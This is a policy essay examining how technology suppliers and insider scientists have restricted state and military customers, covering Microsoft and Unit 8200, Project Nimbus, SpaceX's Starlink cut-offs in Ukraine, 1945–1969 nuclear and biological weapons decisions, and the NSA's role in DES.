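Unit 8200 intercepts communications for the Israeli army, much as the NSA does for the United States. In late 2021 its commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Nadella backed Sariel's plan for a separate area within Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, according to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, part of a joint investigation with the Guardian and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call. The unit could keep the calls of tens of thousands of Palestinians it considered suspects on its own servers, but Azure let it keep the calls of millions. Several sources described the goal as storing "a million calls an hour".

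The reporters interviewed 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, and the Guardian obtained internal Microsoft documents. The documents suggest that by July 2025 the company's Dutch data centres held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. The reporters could not tell how much of it belonged to Unit 8200, because dozens of army units buy Microsoft's cloud services.

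SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Reduces Israel’s Access to Cloud and AI Products*, an Associated Press story, reports that the Israeli military used Azure to transcribe and translate intercepted calls and messages, then checked the results against its own AI systems for targeting airstrikes. Three intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that Unit 8200's archive had helped to plan lethal strikes in Gaza. An officer who served in the West Bank said that when the army wanted to arrest someone but lacked a good enough reason, the archive was "where they find the excuse". Other sources said the archive had saved Israeli lives by revealing planned attacks.

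Microsoft replied that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity and that it had never known of the surveillance. The Israeli military denied that Microsoft had worked with it on storing or processing data. Microsoft later found information in its own records that is hard to reconcile with the military's denial.

### Why the first review found no breach

In May 2025, three months before the investigation appeared, Microsoft (2025) had published the results of an earlier review. The company had interviewed dozens of employees, examined documents and hired an outside firm. It found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms. In the same statement, Microsoft acknowledged selling advanced AI and cloud services to the Israeli military during the war (Biesecker, Burke and Mednick, 2025).

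The review had large gaps, some of which Microsoft pointed out. The company cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers and devices, and other companies run the ministry's government cloud. Microsoft also promises not to open customers' files on Azure in this kind of investigation. The reviewers therefore depended on what employees knew and were willing to report.

Some employees may have known a good deal. Microsoft engineers worked with Unit 8200 every day, and some had served in it. An intelligence source told +972 Magazine that the unit was not supposed to tell executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary exactly what it was storing. The source said the executives could easily guess, since they knew the files were audio and that the unit had run out of space. If this is right, the local office had strong hints that either never reached the reviewers or did not lead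 them to investigate further.

The accusation behind the first review was also vaguer. The Guardian's August report named a unit, a type of data and the country where the servers were located, so investigators knew which accounts to look at. The report described a use that Microsoft's standard terms clearly prohibit.

### What Microsoft could check and what it disabled

On 15 August Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate, with help from technical consultants. Smith (2025) told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that nobody had opened the ministry's files. The investigators instead read Microsoft's business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. They found evidence that the ministry had stored data in the Netherlands and used AI services, which supported parts of the Guardian's report.

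Records like these can show that a customer is storing an enormous amount of data, but they may not show whether the data is phone calls or satellite photographs. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft "could not access" because of its privacy commitments. Microsoft had the contractual right and the technical means to act, but it learned that it should only because of a leak.

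Microsoft disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions on 25 September, seven weeks after the Guardian's report. The ministry lost specific cloud storage and AI services, but Microsoft continued other work for it, including cybersecurity. Hossam Nasr, an organiser of the protests who was among more than a dozen employees fired or arrested, called the cut-off an unprecedented win but said it affected only "a small subset of services to only one unit". Microsoft would not tell the Associated Press how it would stop the military from moving the surveillance to one of its hundreds of other Azure subscriptions.

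By then, Unit 8200 had probably moved the data off Microsoft's cloud. GeekWire, citing the Guardian's sources, reported that the unit moved it in early August and planned to put it on Amazon Web Services, a rival cloud. According to *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025), Israeli officials said the unit had backed everything up and lost no operational capability. Officials have an obvious reason to play down the damage, but their account is plausible because a customer that learns of a violation from the newspaper has time to copy its files while the supplier investigates. Microsoft ended its own part in the project, but that did not necessarily end the surveillance.

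Microsoft seems to have lost fairly little by refusing. In 2023 it had expected the partnership with Unit 8200 to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years, a small sum for a company of its size, and it kept most of its business with the Israeli military. Israel also had no power over Microsoft's other customers comparable to what the US government used against Anthropic. The pressure to act came from journalists, employees and, to a lesser extent, investors. Sixty shareholders had asked for better monitoring of customers who misuse AI, but together they held only $80 million in shares.

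Smith's position had changed since 2018, when he promised the American military all the technology Microsoft creates. In 2025 he wrote that Microsoft, like every company, decides what to offer its customers. The two statements concern different governments, so they don't show whether Microsoft would cut off the Pentagon.

### What the later reviews added

In June 2026 Microsoft published a final account, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*. Covington's findings had not changed. Microsoft had given the ministry a chance to show that it had used the disabled services properly, but the summary does not say how the ministry responded. The Decoder points out that nobody examined the data's contents. Microsoft therefore acted on strong circumstantial evidence, which is probably the best evidence a supplier can get if it refuses to read its customers' files.

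A month earlier, JNS had relayed an Israeli press report that Microsoft was investigating its Israeli branch and had put its French office in charge of the branch in the meantime. Several managers in the branch's government division had reportedly left. The final account does not mention the departures.

Microsoft has announced changes to how it works with security agencies. It will strengthen its checks before signing national security contracts, and staff can now anonymously report concerns about how customers use its technology. It will also review how it manages employees' security clearances in some countries. That last change could matter a great deal, because a cleared employee may be the only person in the company who knows what a customer is doing. But none of the changes lets Microsoft see inside a customer's account.

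### Project Nimbus: terms that rule out a cut-off

Google and Amazon also sell cloud and AI services to the Israeli government, including its military, under a $1.2 billion contract called Project Nimbus. The contract's reported terms would make it very hard for either company to restrict the military's use of its services, as Microsoft did.

The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025) quotes an internal assessment, made before Google won the contract in 2021, that predicted "very limited visibility" into how Israel would use the service. Google could not restrict what the defence ministry and security agencies moved to the cloud, and customers could use the services for any purpose that was legal under the laws that applied to them. This is close to the "all lawful uses" term that the Pentagon demanded five years later, except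 that the relevant law was Israeli rather than American.

Google planned a team of Israeli employees with security clearances, who would receive information from the government that they could not share with the rest of the company. The team might therefore learn how the military used the system without the people who had the authority to object finding out.

A consultancy that Google hired advised it to withhold AI tools from the Israeli military. Google nevertheless made its full set of cloud AI tools available to Israeli state customers, including the defence ministry, according to The Intercept. The company had estimated that a cloud data centre for Israel could bring in $3.3 billion from the government and private firms between 2023 and 2027.

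Google says its usual terms of service and acceptable use policy govern Nimbus, and that the contract is not aimed at military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. But The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google’s Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024) cites an Israeli government overview under which only an "adjusted" version of the terms applies. Israel's finance ministry calls this version confidential. A Google lawyer had warned executives that Israel could change the contract unilaterally.

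In October 2025, +972 Magazine and its partners reported on a leaked final version of the contract. According to their report, which The Wire republished, the contract bars Google and Amazon from restricting how Israel uses their products, even if the use breaches their terms of service.

Unit 8200 reportedly planned to move its archive to Amazon. If the army moved the data under the Nimbus contract, it replaced a supplier that could cut off the service with one that had agreed not to. No public evidence shows which contract covered the move, and Amazon did not answer the Guardian's questions about it.

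### How SpaceX controls Starlink

A Starlink terminal is a dish that connects to the internet through SpaceX's satellites. Ukraine has relied on the service since the start of the war for military communications and drones, and for public institutions such as hospitals and schools. SpaceX operates the network, so it can switch off service to an area or a particular terminal, and limit how fast a terminal may travel while connected. To do this, it needs only information about the terminal, not the content of messages.

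| Date | Restriction | Who reportedly decided |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Service cut in areas including Kherson | Musk |
| Before September 2023 | No extension of coverage for a Ukrainian operation near Crimea | Musk |
| February 2026 | Service in Ukraine only for registered terminals | Ukraine's government, working with SpaceX |
| October 2026 | A limit of 100 mph on terminals used by Ukrainian forces | SpaceX |

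The most serious reported case took place in late September 2022, while Ukraine was trying to retake territory around Kherson, in the south. Reuters (2025), citing three anonymous people familiar with the order, reported that Musk told a senior engineer to cut Starlink coverage there and that staff complied. Ukrainian forces lost communications, surveillance drones went dark, and artillery units that used Starlink to aim struggled, according to Semafor's *Musk reportedly limited Ukraine’s Starlink access during 2022 counteroffensive* (2025).

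The Crimea dispute became public earlier. Dennis and Tiron (2023) reported in *Elon Musk’s Starlink service denial in Ukraine war operation prompts Senate scrutiny* that the Senate Armed Services Committee was examining the national security issues raised by Musk's decision not to extend Starlink for a Ukrainian operation. Refusing to extend coverage is easier to defend than withdrawing it, because commanders who know that an area has no service can choose another plan or target. Troops around Kherson reportedly lost a connection they were already using.

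### Who decided after the Pentagon contract

In 2023 the Pentagon signed its own contract for Starlink service in Ukraine. The events of 2026 suggest that this shifted decisions about coverage from Musk to American officials only in part, if at all, even though a government that pays for coverage can write its requirements into the contract.

By then Russian forces were using Starlink too, although US sanctions forbid it. They mounted terminals on attack drones, which could then resist jamming and strike deeper into Ukraine. SpaceX blocked service inside Russia, but Starlink remained active in much of occupied Ukraine, partly at Kyiv's request, according to Kyiv Independent's *Starlink ‘catastrophe’ for Russia as Musk shuts down access across front line*. Switching off an area could not solve this problem, because both armies were using the network along the same front line.

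Ukraine's government proposed a "whitelist" that would allow only registered Starlink terminals to work in Ukraine. UNN's *Ukraine launches Starlink "whitelist" in response to Russian use of terminals* explains that civilians could register at a public service centre and businesses through an online portal. Soldiers registered through a separate secure channel and did not have to hand their own terminals over to their units. Ukraine decided which users were authorised, and SpaceX disconnected the others.

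The block took effect on 5 February 2026. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, called it a "catastrophe" for the Russians, and a pro-Kremlin blogger admitted that they had no alternative for the moment. Ukrainian commanders gave the Kyiv Independent more cautious accounts. Some said Russian assaults had slowed, others saw no change, and one drone operator expected the block to help for only a few weeks.

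The restriction, which the customer had asked for, also cut off some Ukrainians, because it could disconnect soldiers who had not yet registered. Kent, Vlasova and colleagues (2026), in *Ukrainian Defense Ministry says Starlink terminals used by Russia in Ukraine*, quote an officer, Tetiana Chornovol, whose two combat positions lost communications until her unit brought in another system.

Eight months later, SpaceX imposed a restriction that Ukraine apparently had not requested. Overnight on 14 October, it limited terminals used by Ukrainian forces to 100 mph (about 160 km/h), which disrupted several missions, according to NV's *SpaceX restricts Starlink use on Ukrainian military drones, disrupting missions* (2026). Serhii Sternenko, a former defence ministry adviser, reported the restriction, and Beskrestnov, by then an adviser to the president, confirmed it. Meduza's *Ukrainian military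 says SpaceX restricted Starlink terminals without warning* (2026) added that the change slowed the drones that rely on Starlink.

According to Sputnik's *'Ukraine Military Violated Starlink Terms of Service'* (2026), Musk said that Ukraine had broken the terms by using the civilian service for offensive drone attacks, and that SpaceX had closed the loophole. Sputnik is Russian state media and has an interest in publicising a quarrel between Ukraine and its supplier, so its account of Musk's reasons needs confirmation. The Ukrainian reports do support the claim that SpaceX restricted the terminals.

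A speed limit is a crude way to enforce a ban on attack drones. A terminal moving at 120 mph is probably on an aircraft, but SpaceX cannot tell from its speed whether the aircraft carries explosives or a camera. The limit would block a fast reconnaissance drone but not a slow attack drone. OpenAI has a similar problem with its classifiers when permitted and forbidden uses produce the same request.

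The October restriction might have affected only terminals outside the Pentagon's contract. Soldiers use many terminals that they or volunteers bought, and Musk reportedly described the restricted service as civilian. If the restriction was limited to terminals outside the contract, the contract may protect the terminals it covers and leave SpaceX free to set terms for the others.

Washington also appears to have some say. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government-backed outlet, reported in *Ukraine Sought Trump’s Approval to Use Starlink on Russian Territory, Zelenskyy Says* that, according to President Zelenskyy, his defence ministry had sought American approval, and more than $1 billion, to use Starlink for defence on Russian territory. Kyiv evidently thought that the US government could help to extend coverage, but it may have needed approval because of American sanctions rather than because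 the Pentagon controls the network. Musk made the reported decisions before the contract, and since then Ukraine, SpaceX and probably Washington have each made or influenced some of them.

### Why one restriction had more effect than the other

Microsoft and SpaceX could both act because they ran their services themselves and had not promised to keep them running whatever happened. Microsoft had the clearer rule, since its terms explicitly banned mass surveillance of civilians, but it took seven weeks to enforce it after learning of the breach from the press. SpaceX could act overnight without having to prove anything first.

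The bigger difference was how easily each customer could find a replacement. Unit 8200 reportedly had another cloud in mind before Microsoft finished its review. Ukrainian soldiers at the front depended on Starlink, which was far harder to replace in the middle of an operation. As in the bargaining example, the difficulty of replacing the supplier protects its limit, but it might also lead a military to regard the supplier as a danger.

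The D.C. Circuit accepted a fear of this kind when it upheld Anthropic's exclusion, although the government never identified an operation that Anthropic had interrupted. SpaceX reportedly interrupted one in 2022, yet in May 2026 the Pentagon named it among the suppliers for its classified networks. The cases differ because SpaceX accepted lawful use on those networks and the reported interruption affected Ukraine's forces. Still, the contrast suggests that the Pentagon's trust in a supplier depends on more than whether it has cut off a military user.

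### Whether a supplier should have this power

Berger, who studies surveillance law, argues that a technology company may sometimes be the only effective check on a state's surveillance. Israel's intelligence services failed to foresee the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, so they have strong reasons to collect everything they can. Courts in many democracies tend to defer to the government on national security, and officials inside the system are unlikely to restrain surveillance. No Israeli court or regulator is reported to have stopped Unit 8200 from storing millions of people's calls, but Microsoft at least withdrew its own servers.

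Berger also sees problems with relying on companies. If Microsoft objects to an agency's surveillance on Azure, it is not obvious why it should accept that agency's use of Word, Excel or Windows. A company may also cut off a lawful and justified programme. If cut-offs become common, security agencies will avoid depending on private suppliers, especially foreign ones. Another response is to buy from a private supplier but forbid it to restrict the service, as in Nimbus.

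The objection is much stronger when the service supports troops in combat. Ukraine's elected government was trying to retake its own territory when Musk reportedly ordered the cut around Kherson, so the democratic-accountability argument against private limits is unusually strong in this case. Soldiers who lose communications during an attack cannot wait for a review. A company may reasonably fear that its product will help widen a war, and it does not have to take part in every operation. But one person who controls an essential network is poorly placed to judge the military consequences of switching it off.

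A supplier could reduce some of this risk by giving notice before it withdraws a service that troops already rely on. But notice also gives the customer time to move its work elsewhere, as Unit 8200 apparently did. That may be acceptable when the alternative is to cut off soldiers under fire, but less acceptable when the service is a surveillance archive that the unit can copy in a few weeks.

Governments could also take part in the decision. Berger suggests that American lawmakers consider whether the federal government should have a say when an American company cuts off a security agency, though he warns that this could lead to hasty restrictions on companies. The White House's June 2026 memorandum goes further, requiring government approval before a company disables military or intelligence AI. Such a rule would protect troops from an owner who changes his mind during a battle. If Israel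 had imposed one on Microsoft, the rule would also have kept Unit 8200's archive online until the Israeli government agreed to let the company switch it off.

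## Nuclear and biological weapons: what scientists on the inside could control

Microsoft and SpaceX could restrict a military customer because they owned the services it used. The scientists who worked on American nuclear and biological weapons were employees or advisers of the government that owned the weapons, so they mostly had to rely on persuasion. They failed to prevent the surprise use of the atomic bomb in 1945 and the development of the hydrogen bomb after 1949. They had more success arguing for coded locks on nuclear weapons, and the biologist Matthew Meselson helped bring about President Nixon's 1969 decision to give up biological weapons.

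### The appeals of 1945

On 1 June 1945 the Interim Committee, which advised the secretary of war on the atomic bomb, concluded that the United States should use it against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. The physicist Arthur Compton told staff at the University of Chicago laboratory that had built the first nuclear reactor. Seven of them, led by James Franck, finished a reply by 11 June.

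In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) asked the government to show the bomb first in a desert or on a barren island to representatives of the United Nations, as the wartime alliance was then called. They wrote that the United States might afterwards use it on Japan if the allies and the American public approved. Their larger aim was international control of nuclear material, either by rationing uranium ore or by accounting for every pound mined.

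The Franck Report argued mainly from American security. It said secrecy would fail because foreign scientists already knew the basic physics. Other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the United States would be badly placed in an arms race because its industry was crowded into a few cities. A surprise attack on Japan would also destroy the trust needed for an agreement on international control. Even if such an agreement was hopeless, the report argued, it would be better to delay revealing the bomb, so that rivals started later and the American lead grew. The estimate of three or four years was close, as the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949.

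Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June to give to Henry Stimson, the secretary of war. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), an aide told him falsely that Stimson was out of town, so he left it with an assistant. Stimson may never have seen it. Compton had attached a note complaining that the scientists ignored the lives the bomb would probably save. The complaint was not quite fair, because they did discuss American lives but thought a later arms race might take more of them.

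Four days later the Interim Committee's scientific panel, which included J. Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, rejected a demonstration. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) could think of no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". Officials who wanted to use the bomb without a demonstration could therefore cite more senior scientists than Franck's group. But the panel wanted the government to tell Britain, Russia, France and China about the bomb before it was used, and it disclaimed any "special competence" in political and military questions.

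Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's committee, then tried to reach President Truman. He had helped start the bomb project by writing the 1939 letter that Albert Einstein signed. In *A Petition to the President of the United States*, Szilard (1945) asked Truman not to use atomic bombs unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them, and even then to weigh the moral responsibilities first. Szilard had opposed any use in his original draft, but he and 69 colleagues signed a final version accepting that the bomb might be an effective weapon.

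General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, insisted that the petition go through official channels, which led to him. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) describes how Szilard gave it to Compton, who gave it to an officer under Groves. Groves held it until August, then sent it to Stimson's office. An assistant filed it as secret, and Truman never saw it.

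Secrecy also limited who could sign the petition, since many people on the project did not know they were building a bomb. At the Oak Ridge site in Tennessee, military authorities stopped the petition from circulating because it implied that a usable weapon existed. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer persuaded the physicist Edward Teller not to collect signatures.

By July the Chicago scientists had little to withhold, since the Army had atomic bombs, as the petition's signers acknowledged. Some of them nevertheless suffered for protesting. Groves looked for evidence that Szilard had broken secrecy rules but found none he could use. The museum writes that few of the other signers kept working on weapons after the war, because they could not get security clearances or because they objected to the work. Gene Dannen, who transcribed Szilard's petition, found two government lists that sorted the signers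 into "Important" and "Not Important". Many entries gave the date the signer's job ended. He infers that officials used the lists to retaliate, which is plausible but not proven.

The scientists had more influence on public debate once the bomb was no longer secret. Members of Franck's group helped found the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which printed a censored version of their report in May 1946.

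### The hydrogen bomb

After the Soviet test of 1949, some scientists and officials called for a hydrogen bomb, known as the Super. It would use an ordinary atomic bomb to ignite a far more powerful reaction in forms of hydrogen. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that developed nuclear weapons, asked its scientific advisers whether to make the Super a high priority.

The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Oppenheimer, unanimously opposed an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. Six of the eight members present wanted the United States to promise unconditionally never to build it. The other two, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to join such a pledge. The members opposed the effort even though they thought a determined attempt had a better than even chance of success within five years. They still supported other nuclear arms, and in the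 same report they recommended more work on atomic weapons for the battlefield and studies on producing more nuclear explosive.

*Atomic Shield*, Hewlett and Duncan's official history of the commission, describes the opposing case made by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services.

| Question | Advisory committee | Joint Chiefs |
|---|---|---|
| What if the Soviet Union built one? | Existing atomic bombs would be enough for retaliation | Soviet possession without an American equivalent would be "intolerable" |
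| Would it make war less likely? | An American project would not deter a Soviet one | The weapon might deter war |
| Was it morally different? | It could become a weapon of genocide | It was folly to call one weapon more moral than another in war |
| What should the government do? | Avoid an all-out effort, with six members against ever building it | Establish at once whether it would work, without a "crash" programme |

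Unlike the appeals of 1945, this advice reached the president. The State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949* records that the commissioners sent Truman the question along with the committee's views. He asked three officials to advise him. According to Time's *The Atom*, the secretaries of state and defence voted to go ahead, while David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, voted against. In his *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* of 31 January 1950, Truman announced that work would continue. He had complained of being "blitzed" by the military, but History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb* concludes that he had little doubt about the outcome.

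Hewlett and Duncan partly blame the opponents' tactics. They write that the advisers, by arguing on moral and political grounds, lost the protection technical experts usually enjoy and exposed themselves to political attack. Senator Brien McMahon, who led the congressional committee on atomic energy, also thought the advisers had gone far beyond their competence. But the Joint Chiefs made political claims too, for example about what the American people expected, and McMahon himself spoke of "total evil". A purely technical objection would probably also have failed, because the advisers thought the bomb could be built.

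The advisers also argued from incomplete information. Henry Smyth and John Manley, both on the commission's side, noted that the military had full access to the commission's technical data but shared almost nothing about its estimates of how useful the weapon would be. A supplier whose model runs on a classified network is in a similar position.

Scientists might have slowed the hydrogen bomb project by refusing to work on it. A commission study found that an all-out effort would require bringing talented wartime staff back to Los Alamos. But enough scientists were willing to do the work, and in July 1952 the government opened a second weapons laboratory for Teller at Livermore, California. The United States exploded its first hydrogen device that November.

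The Soviet Union followed with a thermonuclear test in August 1953, although the committee's majority had thought it far from certain that the Soviets would succeed within ten years. Herbert York, Livermore's first director, nevertheless argued in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee's advice had been basically correct. Andrei Sakharov, who worked on the Soviet bomb, later wrote that Soviet leaders would have seen American restraint as a trick or a weakness. If he was right, the pledge that Fermi and Rabi proposed had little chance of success.

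In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission withdrew Oppenheimer's security clearance after hearings in which his opposition to the hydrogen bomb was one of the issues.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a coded lock built into a nuclear weapon. It interrupts the arming circuit, so even troops who have the weapon and know how to fire it cannot arm it until someone enters the right code. A higher headquarters keeps the code and releases it only when the weapon's use has the necessary approval. Early locks were electromechanical, and later ones could disable the weapon after several wrong attempts. A thief with enough time and skill might still take the weapon apart, so the lock mainly gives the owner time to recover it.

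Analysts began studying the danger some years before the military had such locks. The President and the Bomb's *Document Library* lists an October 1958 study of accidental and unauthorised detonation, written by Fred Iklé of RAND, a research institute that worked closely with the Air Force. Later accounts credit him with helping to start the work on coded locks.

The problem became more urgent as the United States placed nuclear weapons with its NATO allies. Members of Congress inspected bases in Europe in late 1960 with Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist, and were alarmed at how few Americans stood between allied forces and the weapons. Engineers at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the non-nuclear parts of the weapons, had a prototype lock to show Congress by the spring of 1961.

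Kennedy sent no more nuclear weapons to the allies until there were plans for locks, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified government documents. He had wondered whether the existing arrangements "actually conformed to law". Officials feared that an ally might seize a weapon or that a "psychotic" might try to fire one.

In May 1962 Kennedy's science adviser, Wiesner, set out several options in *Permissive Action Links* (1962), with their costs and completion dates. According to OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*, he also considered the premature use of a weapon during a crisis or in combat. Kennedy chose a broad option, and the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) committed the government to buying devices for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those held by American forces.

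The Joint Chiefs had argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness, and they considered the weapons in Europe safe enough given that troops might have to use them. The objection was reasonable, because a unit under attack might be unable to reach the headquarters that held the code to unlock its weapons, or the lock might jam. To appease the military, the lock's supporters dropped an earlier term that suggested prohibition and called the lock "permissive" instead.

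Even after the order, the Pentagon had not decided whether to fit the devices to Minuteman missiles, which were kept in silos in the United States. The government gave the project its highest national priority in March 1963, but that August the Pentagon put off the decision until it had considered a feasibility report, according to the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963).

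Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, wrote in 2004 that Strategic Air Command had set the unlock codes for its Minuteman missiles to all zeros and left them that way until 1977. The Air Force has denied ever using a code of eight zeros. If Blair was right, the military accepted the locks and then defeated their purpose, and outsiders could not have discovered this by checking that the locks were in place.

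The locks made unauthorised use harder but did not restrict a president who wanted to use the weapons. They may even have helped deployment, because Kennedy's pause on sending weapons to Europe lasted only until there was a plan to lock them.

### Meselson and the end of the biological programme

By the late 1960s the US Army had stockpiled germ weapons that could spread anthrax, tularemia and other diseases. The WMD Center's *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* describes the research laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, the open-air test site in Utah and the factory in Arkansas that loaded the agents into bombs and spray tanks. The Army had also developed weapons to destroy wheat and rice crops.

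Meselson, a Harvard biologist known for showing how DNA copies itself, came to the subject in the summer of 1963, when he worked full-time for the government's Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. He has recalled asking, on a visit to Fort Detrick, why the country made anthrax weapons. His guide answered that they would be much cheaper than nuclear weapons.

Meselson came to see the low cost of biological weapons as a reason to get rid of them. The United States already had nuclear weapons, which few other countries could afford. If it developed a cheap way to kill on the same scale, smaller states could copy it and the American advantage would shrink. Digital Watch's *Fireside chat with Dr Matthew Meselson* describes how he presented scientific and ethical concerns to officials as matters of national security.

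Meselson also worked from outside the government. In 1967 he co-wrote a letter, signed by 5,000 scientists, urging President Johnson to review the policy on chemical and biological weapons and not to use them in Vietnam. When Nixon took office in 1969, Meselson wrote papers for the new national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, who had also taught at Harvard. Harvard Magazine's *A celebration of Matthew Meselson* (2018) quotes Ashton Carter, a former defence secretary, crediting Meselson more than anyone else in the world for the later treaty against biological weapons. Carter was speaking at an event in Meselson's honour, so his praise may be generous.

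Nixon announced on 25 November 1969 that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. Time's *Defense* reported that he had rejected the Pentagon's argument that the country needed the weapons to match the Soviet Union.

Pressure from Congress and the public is one of several other explanations for the decision. CBW Events, a chronology of chemical and biological weapons, records that an NBC broadcast in February 1969 reached Richard McCarthy, a congressman who then campaigned against the programmes. This pressure helps explain why the administration took up the subject, but it doesn't explain very well why Nixon gave up biological weapons entirely and kept lethal chemical weapons for retaliation. Much of the public concern was about nerve gas, which is a chemical weapon.

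Another explanation is that the military lost little by giving up biological weapons. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969) set out existing policies and alternatives for the National Security Council. The wider review, which took about six months, found that biological weapons gave the United States no compelling military advantage. Yet according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*, Nixon ended the programme just as 25 years of technical work had finally succeeded. The results of American field tests in the Pacific are less clear. In *nixon decision of 1969* (Hoffman, 2010), an email exchange with Meselson, the journalist David Hoffman recalls being told that no proper account of the tests had ever been made public.

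The Virtual Biosecurity Center's *President Nixon’s Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (2013) summarises a case study that found a mixture of international, domestic, bureaucratic and personal causes for the decision. Meselson probably contributed by giving officials a strategic reason to do something that was already becoming politically attractive. His influence is easier to see in Nixon's smaller decision, in February 1970, to give up toxins (poisons that living organisms make), which the earlier announcement had not mentioned. Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons* attributes that decision to Meselson alone, but it does so in the introduction to an interview with him.

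Meselson also risked less personally than the Chicago scientists had. He had a post at Harvard and did not need a weapons job, so officials who disliked his advice had little power over his career.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and stockpiling these weapons, opened for signature in 1972. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme, partly under cover of a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, an explanation Meselson at first found plausible. In 1992 President Yeltsin acknowledged the military was responsible, and Meselson's team later traced the deaths to a leak from the site.

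The treaty had no system of inspections. Franck and colleagues had warned in 1945 that no "paper agreement" on nuclear weapons would be enough without effective controls, and this proved true of biological weapons too. The American renunciation could still be worthwhile, since the United States kept its nuclear deterrent and stopped developing a weapon that others might copy. But persuading one government to stop did not let scientists see what another was doing.

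### When insiders succeeded

The scientists had more success when their proposals also served the government's interests. Locks gave the president firmer control over nuclear weapons on allied soil. Ending the biological programme removed a weapon of little use to a nuclear power and made others less likely to copy the programme.

Appealing to the national interest was not enough, though. Franck's committee did so at length, and the advisers of 1949 argued that world opinion of the Super would harm the United States. Both groups failed because officials saw the national interest differently. Franck was asking for a delay during a war, and other Truman advisers feared a Soviet monopoly on the hydrogen bomb. The claim that proposals succeeded when they served the state is also circular if the only evidence that they served it is that officials accepted them. The claim is more convincing for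 biological weapons, because government reviewers had judged their military value to be low before Nixon renounced them.

The government was also divided. Kennedy overruled the Joint Chiefs, who disliked the locks on nuclear weapons, and Nixon overruled the Pentagon, which defended germ weapons. In both cases the scientists could reach the White House without going through the military, whereas Szilard's petition had to go through Groves, who wanted to stop it. Access was not enough, however, because scientists who opposed the hydrogen bomb had it and still failed. With so few cases, it is impossible to separate the effect of access from the effect of how much the government had to give up by agreeing.

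An AI company has some advantages over these scientists. It owns its model, can refuse to sell the next version and still has civilian customers if it does, while the government that employed Szilard already owned the bomb. But Wiesner and Meselson had access to secret information. They also had no product to sell, so officials could treat their proposals as advice, whereas a company that asks for a limit is also negotiating a contract.

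The comparison with locks also fails because the government held the codes. A permissive action link protected the president's control of nuclear weapons against allies and junior officers. A similar safeguard for AI might stop an analyst from running a search that senior officials had not approved, but those officials could unlock it if they wanted the search themselves. The Pentagon would have good reason to want such a safeguard, much as the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons agency had good reason to help Anthropic build its nuclear classifier.

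## Encryption: how the US National Security Agency shaped public standards

The National Security Agency (NSA) has mixed interests in strong encryption because it protects American communications and also reads foreign ones, and both may depend on the same commercial products. The NSA advised on the Data Encryption Standard of 1977, a cipher with well-designed internal tables but a short key. It later supplied Dual EC, a random number generator that very probably contained a back door.

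### The Data Encryption Standard

In the early 1970s a banking customer asked IBM to encrypt the messages between its cash machines and its central computer. Without encryption, a thief could tap the line, record the message that authorises a payment, and resend it until the machine was empty. *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) describes how Coppersmith and other IBM staff developed the cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES).

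The National Bureau of Standards, now called the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), wanted one cipher for all the government's unclassified data. It asked for proposals in 1973 and 1974, chose IBM's, and adopted it in 1977. The bureau relied on the NSA to evaluate the proposals, and some NSA staff moved to the bureau's new computer security programme, according to Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA).

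DES scrambles a message in blocks of 64 bits (ones and zeros), using a secret key of 56 bits. In each of 16 rounds, it mixes part of the key with half of the block and passes the result through eight substitution tables, which replace each group of six bits with four bits. The cipher's strength depends heavily on these tables. If their outputs were simple sums of their inputs, an attacker could find the key with basic algebra.

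Anyone could read the published DES tables, but IBM would not fully explain how it had chosen them. The company said the NSA's tests had produced sensitive information, which the agency had asked it not to discuss. According to the National Bureau of Standards, participants at a workshop on DES questioned whether a public standard should depend on classified criteria. Some critics suspected that the NSA had weakened the tables in a way only it could exploit, and that it had forced IBM to shorten the key.

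### Why the tables were strong

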